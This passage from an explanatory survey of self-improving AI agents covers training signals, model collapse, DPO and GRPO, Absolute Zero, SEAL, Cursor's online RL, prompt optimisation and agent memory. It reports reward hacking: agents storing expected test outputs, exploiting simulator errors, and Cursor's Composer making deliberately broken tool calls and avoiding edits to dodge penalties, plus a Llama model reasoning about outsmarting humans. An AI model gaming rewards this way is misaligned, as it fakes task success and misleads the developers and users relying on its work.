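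In Song and colleagues' tests, the gap grew when a more capable model checked the answers, and shrank when a more capable model wrote them, because its mistakes were harder to spot. The most advanced models have no stronger model to check them. Combining checks widened the gap without a stronger judge. For one small Qwen model, selecting answers by the probability it assigned to "correct" gave a gap of 5.3 points and selecting by its score out of 10 gave 2.8, but keeping only answers that passed both checks gave 7.7.

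A verifier such as a unit test doesn't depend on taste, but it checks only what its author thought to test. Suppose the billing tests cover three dates, and the agent makes 1,000 attempts at writing a date converter. In 700 attempts it converts dates properly, and in 100 it stores the three expected results. All 800 pass and receive the same reward, so training makes both approaches more likely. A person who reviewed one of those 100 converters would probably notice the stored results, but nobody reads most of the code from thousands of training attempts, so a shortcut that is easier to write than a real solution can spread.

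Learned simulators raise a similar problem. Trying things out on real websites or with real robots is slow and sometimes risky, so some researchers train a second model to predict what would happen. WebEvolver predicts the next web page, and WMPO predicts video of a robot's surroundings. Ren and colleagues point out that these simulators can produce plausible but false results. If the simulator shows a confirmation page whenever the agent submits an invoice, even with the customer number missing, then leaving out the number appears to save a step. Training reinforces actions that earn high rewards, so it tends to steer the agent toward cases where the simulator wrongly predicts success. Regular trials in the real environment would expose the error, but they would bring back some of the delay and risk that the simulator was meant to avoid.

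Even an accurate signal can mislead if it is narrow. Ren and colleagues note that long training on a single kind of reward can erode abilities that the model learned earlier and that the reward doesn't measure.

### Training on generated text for many generations

Models fail in a different way when they train on the unfiltered output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. The models first lose rare cases, and by the late stage their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

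The main cause is that every sample is finite. For example, 29 February is one day in 1,461. If a model generates 1,000 training examples with dates spread evenly over a four-year cycle, there is about a 50% chance that none of them falls on 29 February. A new model that learns only from those examples may never produce that date, and then its successors won't either. In the simplest mathematical version, where each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its sample, the process always ends with every new model producing the same single output. A network's limited capacity and imperfect training add further errors.

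Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and text from Wikipedia. They trained the first model on the Wikipedia text and each later model on text generated by the previous one. The later models still learned part of the task but predicted real text less well than the first. When each later model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

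Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that such experiments mostly replace old data with new, whereas in practice data accumulates. They trained series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When the stories generated by each model replaced the previous training set, the error on test stories rose. When the generated stories were added to all the earlier data, including the original stories, the error stayed level or fell. The larger quantity of data wasn't the reason, because the error still rose, though more slowly, with an equally large set of purely generated stories.

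A proof for simple linear models supports this. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the error added in generation i shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. The experiments are small, however, and for images of faces, accumulation slowed the deterioration but did not stop it.

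Others are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. *Position* (2025) quotes the view that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent model collapse. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse, and *Position* argues that researchers use the term in several senses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that the error stays below a limit, but a model can stay below that limit and still stop benefiting from more data.

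Keeping the original data is an easy way to reduce the risk that a self-improving agent loses rare cases. It would not have prevented the failure of the model that gave the same answer to every question, because the reward caused that failure. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far, if at all, the findings on model collapse apply to reinforcement learning.

### Signals for tasks without a verifier

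Several papers from 2026 try to make voting safer when no correct answers are available. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes in each round, and it uses a tool to check answers so that the vote can change. The tool adds information from outside the model, but only for questions it can help with. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards every answer except the winner, even though the correct answer may be in the minority. Its reward uses the whole distribution of answers, which keeps more of what the model produced but adds no outside information.

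*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on the period when the correct answer loses its majority and the reward begins to favor a wrong one. For each question, its method tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often the leader has changed recently, and it intervenes when these measures suggest a problem. Neither measure requires knowing the correct answer, but a question the model has always answered wrongly would look just as stable as one it answers correctly.

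All three methods need answers that a program can compare. Two good memos on whether a company should change its date format may not share a single sentence, so there are no matching answers to count. Training on such tasks has to rely on judges, critiques or people's reactions. Ren and colleagues recommend taking the judge from a different model family than the model it scores, treating disagreement between judges as a sign of uncertainty, reviewing the scoring criteria regularly and keeping a set of human judgments as a reference. That set may not need to be large, since Shafayat and colleagues located the peak in their experiment with 174 problems. But grading 174 memos takes longer than looking up 174 answers, and the graders may disagree.

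## How does experience change a model's parameters?

A passed test or a high score changes a model only after a training program turns it into a loss, the number that gradient descent reduces by adjusting the model's parameters, θ. Programs can build this loss in several ways, which differ mostly in how they use failed attempts.

### Training only on the successes

Suppose the billing agent makes 100 attempts at coding tasks and 30 of them pass the project's tests. Filtered fine-tuning discards the 70 failures and treats the 30 successes as if an expert had written them. For a task x and a successful attempt y, a sequence of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the loss is

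L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Each term is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that came next in the attempt, so reducing L makes the whole attempt more likely. The updated model then produces a new batch of attempts, and the cycle starts again.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes STaR (2022) as one of the first methods to improve a model's reasoning by training it on its own solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the solutions that ended in a correct answer became its next training examples. OpenAI and DeepSeek later applied the same idea on a much larger scale, using reinforcement learning to train o1 and R1.

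Filtering for successful attempts favours easy tasks. If the agent solves nine in ten invoice tasks but only one in ten tax tasks, practising both equally produces nine invoice solutions for every tax solution, although the agent needs the tax practice more. The method also keeps any attempt that got the right result for the wrong reason.

### Learning from a preferred and a rejected answer

A memo about changing the date format can't pass or fail a unit test, but a judge can prefer one memo to another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on such pairs with the loss

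L_DPO(θ) = −log σ( β [ log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log (π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

Here x is the request, y_w the preferred memo and y_l the rejected one. π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely a memo has become. The difference in square brackets is positive if training has favoured the preferred memo. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as this number approaches 1. A larger constant β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because the loss then levels off after a smaller shift.

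At the start, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred memo and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. The loss would be the same if the preferred memo became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two fractions. DPO can therefore make a preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

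*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used DPO without an outside judge. One model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the preference pair. The updated model then wrote and scored the next round of answers. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes methods of this kind as fundamentally limited by the model's current ability to evaluate. In mathematics and programming, much of the research has since moved to rewards that a program can check. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this shift partly to the expense of collecting human preferences.

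### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i receives reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all attempts in the group. The training program then changes θ so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely:

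θ_new = θ_old + η Σ_i A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x)

Suppose the billing agent tries eight times to write a date converter, and two attempts pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass then gets a normalized score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
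|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect on the update. Filtered fine-tuning is closely related to this rule. Zweiger and colleagues show that it follows the gradient of the expected reward when a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, because the failures then drop out of the sum. Subtracting the mean, by contrast, gives failures a negative weight.

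GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model, using a method from an older algorithm called PPO. If ρ is the new probability of a token divided by its old probability, the program maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a token in a successful attempt has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase this value until the model has made new attempts.

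If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often when a task is much too easy or too hard for the agent. If the agent solves a task 1% of the time, 92% of groups contain no success, and if it solves a task 98% of the time, 85% contain no failure. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all passes or all failures. As an agent improves, it therefore needs harder tasks, but it can't learn from tasks far beyond its ability either. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses repeated sampling to separate the problems a model already solves from those it barely reaches and those it never solves, so that training can focus on problems the model can learn from.

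### A model that sets its own tasks

Absolute Zero has the model find suitable tasks itself. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. The same model then has to work out a missing part. If the program were the date converter, the model might have to predict the output for 7 October 2028, find a date that produces 2028281, or write the converter from a description and some examples. In the last case, the system holds back half of the examples for checking, so a program that only stores the visible answers will fail.

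As task-setter, the model receives a reward that depends on its average success rate s as solver:

r_propose = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r_propose = 1 − s otherwise

The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the model solves very rarely, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. A task the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one it solves four times in eight gets 0.5.

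The researchers supplied only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged, but they also chose the three task types, wrote the prompts and built the checks. A program enters the collection only if it runs without errors, avoids packages that could harm the computer and gives the same output when run twice. The update uses a variant of the group-relative advantage that compares each reward with the average for all tasks of the same type and role, rather than the average for attempts at the same question. An attempt at a question that the model always solves can therefore receive a positive advantage, because failed attempts at other questions lower the average.

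Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks written by people. The comparison models below trained on questions that people had collected. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model and training | Collected examples | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
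| + Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| + Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| + Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| + AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The paper's headline result is that the second Absolute Zero model beats the best earlier model by 1.8 points overall, but the two were trained from different starting models. Among models trained from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used 57,000 mathematics examples, scored higher than Absolute Zero. The more impressive finding is that training the Absolute Zero models on coding puzzles they made themselves, with no mathematics questions, raised their mathematics scores by 11 to 15 points.

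Gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Learning to set tasks contributed less than one might expect from the design. When the researchers trained only the solver and left task-setting to a prompt, the plain 7B model scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. They also saw a Llama model produce reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and concluded that training without human tasks still needs human oversight.

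### A model that writes its own training material

SEAL, the system that Zweiger and colleagues built, has the model write its own training material, called a self-edit. Suppose the billing project's handbook explains its date format in one paragraph. Training directly on that paragraph mostly teaches the model to repeat it. A self-edit could instead list consequences of the format, such as "2026280 means 7 October 2026" and "after February, leap years shift every date by one day".

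The inner loop tests such an edit on a copy of the model used only for that purpose. It fine-tunes the copy on the edit to obtain θ′, then evaluates θ′ on questions about the passage without providing the passage again. The outer loop turns the results into a reward and trains the original θ to write more edits like those that helped. It uses filtered fine-tuning because GRPO and PPO were unstable here.

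In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned from passages in SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The outer loop ran for two rounds, each with 50 passages and five edits per passage. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly without access to the passage.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
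| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage + model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage + notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Much of the gain comes from rewriting the text, even before the model learns how to rewrite. With 200 passages, training the model in the outer loop adds only 2.8 points over using the notes it wrote before that training. Zweiger and colleagues also found that prompting for longer notes helped, although the outer loop then added about as much again.

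Their second experiment used test-time training, which adapts the weights to one problem just before the model answers it. The problems were coloured-grid puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. For each puzzle, Llama-3.2-1B chose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and how to vary the examples, for instance by rotating or reflecting the grids. In five attempts at each of eight test puzzles, its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% without any weight change. A configuration designed by people scored 100%. The result shows that a model can learn to choose its training settings, though the test was very small and the researchers had selected puzzles that this small model could solve with good settings.

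Checking one edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so checking a round of 250 edits one after another would take two to three hours. Each check also requires questions with known answers about the passage, and few company handbooks include them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too, but that would bring back the problem of a model grading its own work.

A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold. In practice, both its experiments and SEAL let the model produce only training data and settings, and the update operator that applies them stays fixed.

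### Why new lessons erase old ones

The gradient for a batch of billing tasks is computed only from those tasks and contains no information about the model's other abilities. Training changes whichever parameters make the year-and-day format more likely, and many of these also affect how the model writes dates in other projects. Zweiger and colleagues measured this kind of interference by updating SEAL on one passage at a time and retesting it on all the earlier passages after each update. Its scores on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse.

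Test-time training that discards its changes after each answer avoids the problem, but then nothing lasts. For lasting updates, a common precaution is to change fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large table of weights W and learns a correction made from two narrow tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Training them takes fewer computing resources and leaves W unchanged, so a company can remove the correction or load it only for the billing project. But SEAL's passage experiments used LoRA, and the model still forgot earlier material as updates accumulated.

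Replay counters forgetting by mixing old examples into each new batch, so that the gradient also reflects the old tasks. This requires the old data, which a company fine-tuning someone else's model usually doesn't have. Zweiger and colleagues propose two other remedies for SEAL: lowering the reward for edits that damage earlier knowledge, and restricting updates to directions in θ that leave the answers to old questions unchanged.

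A developer can also restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of θ. Ren and colleagues trace this approach to Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undid self-modifications to keep long-term reward accelerating. A checkpoint helps only if someone notices what the model has lost, which may be something the tests don't cover, such as its safety training.

### Updates from live users

The code editor Cursor already updates model parameters from the behaviour of its users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

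0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward learns to stay silent when acceptance is less likely than that.

The gradient formula is valid only for actions taken by the current version of the model, so old data quickly loses its value. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a checkpoint and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore probably barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model mostly learned to leave out suggestions that users would have rejected.

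*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Software in the editor converts users' reactions into rewards, and a training program uses them to adjust all the weights. Cursor deploys the new version only if it passes regression tests. A cycle takes about five hours. The gains were modest, but they were measured on live users rather than a benchmark. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

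Composer also found ways around the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since unwritten code couldn't earn a bad score. The engineers noticed through monitoring that it was editing less, and they changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because users who want working code will object. That depends on whether the reward reflects their objections, and in both cases the engineers had to fix the reward.

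Cursor designs the reward, runs the training and chooses the tests. Jackson and colleagues write, "If the results are good, we deploy the checkpoint." This leaves open whether a person approves each version or whether it is deployed automatically if it passes the tests.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Tab improved mainly by being more selective. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable rewards does anything deeper, and much of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

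pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 10.5%. With 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises its success rate on A to 90% and lowers its success rate on B to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, which makes the model much more useful, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve B.

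Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts, was small, but the base models they were trained from overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models also assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had selected among solutions the base models could already produce. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, extended what a model could solve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current reinforcement learning mostly preserves the set of problems a model can solve.

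*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular kinds of content. A short period of training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, formatting and the boundaries between reasoning steps, and weakened features for a problem's subject matter. Adding the strengthened features to the original model made it as accurate as the trained model, within the margin of error. This fits the view that training reorganises existing knowledge, at least when the training is short.

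A model given 256 attempts at a problem may reach the right answer by a lucky guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and by that measure training helps at every k. Yue and colleagues had already checked some solutions by hand, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Their coding results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program almost never passes a full set of unit tests by accident. The possibility of lucky guesses probably weakens the case from mathematics but doesn't remove it.

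Experiments that control what a model has learned beforehand give better evidence for new abilities. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models individual functions but never showed them combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and this skill carried over to new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a small model learned to combine remembered facts with facts in its input only if it could already use each kind of fact separately.

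*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows why having the separate skills may still not be enough. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. In that order, they turn 28314 into 83142 and then 13142. Qu trained three small models on both operations, gave some of them worked examples of combinations, and then gave all three the same GRPO training. The figures are percentages of correct attempts at new combinations, before and after GRPO.

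| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, no combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| + 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| + 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

All three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing without examples because every attempt failed and every advantage was zero. Gemma did equally badly on the test problems, but according to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for it to start learning. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern with chains of four text operations. Accuracy stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning, while a supervised warm-up raised it to 40–48% and further reinforcement learning raised it to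 50–61%.

Qu concludes that the effect of training depends on what the model can already do. If it already solves a problem occasionally, training mostly makes the solution reliable. If it has the parts of a solution and sometimes combines them by chance, training can add something close to a new ability. For instance, Qwen3's pass@64 rose from 18% to 48% with 100 examples. If the model never succeeds, rewards for correct answers can't help, and someone has to supply examples, easier tasks or credit for partial progress.

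The effect of training also depends on other parts of a model's history. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints of a model with one billion parameters. According to Qu, reinforcement learning alone improved results at both small and large k, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mostly sharpened abilities the model already had. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training can teach a model which of several strategies suits which problem, provided that its original training data contained those strategies.

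The largest base model in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests had 32 billion parameters, and Qu's models had fewer than two billion. Yue and colleagues think longer training, better exploration and many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce new reasoning. An agent that edits code, runs it and reads the errors gets that kind of interaction, but most of the evidence in this dispute comes from models that answer a question once and receive a score.

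## How does experience change prompts, memory and tools?

A company that can't train its agent's model can still change how the agent behaves. A frozen model will act differently after the scaffold turns a failure into an instruction, a note or a piece of code.

### Rewriting the prompt

Suppose the billing agent starts with this standing instruction:

> Write the code that the task describes and make the tests pass.

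After several failures, a better version might read:

> Write the code that the task describes and make the tests pass. Before you handle dates, look up how the project stores them. The billing code uses the year followed by the day of the year, so 7 October 2026 is 2026280. Remember leap years.

A programmer could make this edit by hand. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate it with a program that repeats four steps:

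1. Take a prompt from a pool of candidates and run the agent with it on a few tasks. Save the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any text that the evaluation produced, such as an error message.
2. Show this record to a language model, which works out in words what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
3. Run the agent on the same few tasks with the new version, and discard it if the score hasn't risen.
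4. Test a surviving version on a separate set of validation tasks and add it to the pool.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks.

The choice of prompt in step 1 matters a lot. Suppose prompt A has the top score on the invoice and refund tasks, while prompt B has the top score on the tax task but a lower average. A program that always edits the prompt with the highest average would never build on B. GEPA keeps every prompt that leads on at least one validation task and drops those that another prompt beats on every task. It then picks among the rest in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads, so it would choose A two-thirds of the time and B one-third.

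This method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on four sets of tasks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always edited the best prompt. On one set, always editing the best prompt lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4, although every accepted edit had raised the score on the few tasks used to test it.

GEPA can expand a one-sentence prompt into about a page of advice. One test system answers questions that require several documents, and its second step is to write a new search query. The original prompt for that step was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The new prompt instructed the model to search for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a parish and the question concerns the whole region, the query should name the region. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the system's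 score rose from 38 to 69.

### Advice in words compared with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. In each test, GRPO used 24,000 attempts to adjust the parameters of Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Start | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
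| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA needs fewer attempts than GRPO because it learns more from each one. GRPO reduces a failed attempt to a single number, whereas GEPA uses the text of error messages, which may name the faulty line and the expected format. GEPA spent most of its attempts choosing between prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 attempts on training tasks to reach its best results.

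GEPA did better in this comparison, where attempts were scarce, but the result might differ with a larger budget. Agrawal and colleagues mention that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts for GRPO. On HotpotQA, the model mostly lacked an understanding of what the step was for, which a page of text can supply. On AIME, the exception in the table, it probably lacked skill at long calculations, which is harder to teach through written advice.

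### Keeping notes between tasks

A prompt optimiser usually works through a fixed set of tasks before anyone uses the result, whereas memory lets an agent learn as tasks arrive. The project page of Ren and colleagues' survey, *Self-Improvement in Foundation Model Based Agentic Systems* (2026), lists the basic memory operations as create, read, update and delete. In the billing project, the agent would create a note about the date format, read it before the next date task, update it after encountering a leap year, and delete it if the company switched to ordinary dates.

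In Reflexion, an early system from 2023, the model wrote a comment on what had gone wrong after a failed attempt, and the scaffold added the comment to the input for the next attempt. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises such methods because the text they build is used for only one interaction, so knowledge doesn't accumulate over the long term.

Dynamic Cheatsheet (2025) accumulates lessons in a document that the model revises after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which this failed on AppWorld, a set of tasks where an agent writes code to operate simulated applications such as email. After 60 updates, the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that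 the agent scored without notes.

Repeated rewriting can lose old lessons because each one has to survive every update. If a lesson had a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have only a 55% chance of surviving 60 of them. The model also tends to shorten long documents, and later rewrites then start from a text that lacks the dropped details.

### Editing one entry at a time

ACE, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, avoids rewriting the whole document. It stores lessons as separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. In the billing project, the memory might contain:

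```
[date-1]  helpful 4, harmful 0
Billing dates are the year followed by the day of the year.
```

After a task that involved a date in 2028, it might contain:

```
[date-1]  helpful 5, harmful 0
Billing dates are the year followed by the day of the year.

[date-2]  helpful 0, harmful 0
In leap years, dates after 29 February move by one day.
```

The model plays three roles. The Generator attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and draws out lessons. The Curator turns these lessons into short new entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the memory, so the model never rewrites date-1.

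ACE also compares the meaning of entries numerically and removes duplicates. This limits repetition in the memory, but it could also remove useful details. For example, "Billing dates count from day 1" and "archive dates count from day 0" are so similar that ACE might delete one as a duplicate, and the agent would lose the rule for that type of date.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4 when it learned from training tasks with known answers. It still reached 57.2 without the answers, because the agent could run its code to see whether it worked. Zhang and colleagues report that GEPA scored 46.4 on the same test and used 1,434 attempts, compared with 357 for ACE. However, they may not have tuned GEPA as well as their own method.

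Ablations, which remove parts of the system one at a time, suggest that the itemised notes matter most. A version with no separate Reflector and only one pass through the training tasks scored 55.1, achieving 12.7 points of the full system's 17-point gain. The Reflector added 1.7 points and further passes added 2.6. When learning during the test itself, ACE beat Dynamic Cheatsheet by 59.5 to 51.9, but ACE had first warmed up on the training tasks. Without the warm-up, it scored 56.1.

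The results were worse when the environment gave no feedback. FiNER tests how well a model labels terms in financial reports, where nothing visible happens when a label is wrong. The model scored 70.7% without notes. When ACE learned during the test, it scored 76.7% if it received the correct answers afterwards and 67.3% if it did not. The procedure for writing and merging notes was the same in both cases, which supports the view that reliable feedback is the bottleneck.

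### Learning strategies from failures

A note such as date-1 is useful in one project. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, try to store lessons that apply more widely. After each task, a judge (the same model with different instructions) labels the attempt a success or a failure. The model then writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. A success yields a strategy to repeat, and a failure yields a mistake to avoid. From the billing failure, the model might write:

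> **Check stored formats first.** Before writing code that uses a value, read an existing record to confirm how the project represents it, rather than assuming the usual format.

For the next task, the scaffold converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar earlier request, and adds the items from that task to the model's instructions. By default it retrieves items from only one earlier task. It also asks the agent to discuss at each step whether an item applies, so the agent can ignore a poor match.

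| Model and test | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, websites (WebArena) | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, websites | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, websites | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, software faults | 54.0% | 57.4% |

The agents also took fewer steps. On the software tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 27.5 steps on average instead of 30.3.

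Learning from failures contributed to these gains. On the shopping websites, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. An older method that stores whole workflows fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it also received failed attempts, presumably because a failed workflow is a poor example to copy without an explanation of what is wrong with it.

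The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on these shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% and found little difference in the results. This seems to conflict with ACE's losses on financial labels. The difference may arise because "check the stored format first" is sensible advice even if the judge mislabelled the attempt that inspired it, whereas a wrong rule for labelling a financial term leads to wrong labels.

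ReasoningBank adds new items but never revises or deletes old ones. Ouyang and colleagues chose this to keep the experiment simple, but it means stale lessons stay in the memory. If the billing project switched to ordinary dates in January, a request about dates would still retrieve the old lesson, because similarity of meaning doesn't show whether a lesson is current. ACE could count the old entry as harmful, but only after it had misled the agent at least once.

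### Turning experience into tools

An agent can also save what it learns as code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, wrote small programs to carry out tasks. When a check by the language model indicated that a program had worked, the agent stored it in a library with a description. For a later task, it looked up programs whose descriptions were similar to the task and could call them from new programs. For example, a program for making a pickaxe could use an existing program for collecting wood.

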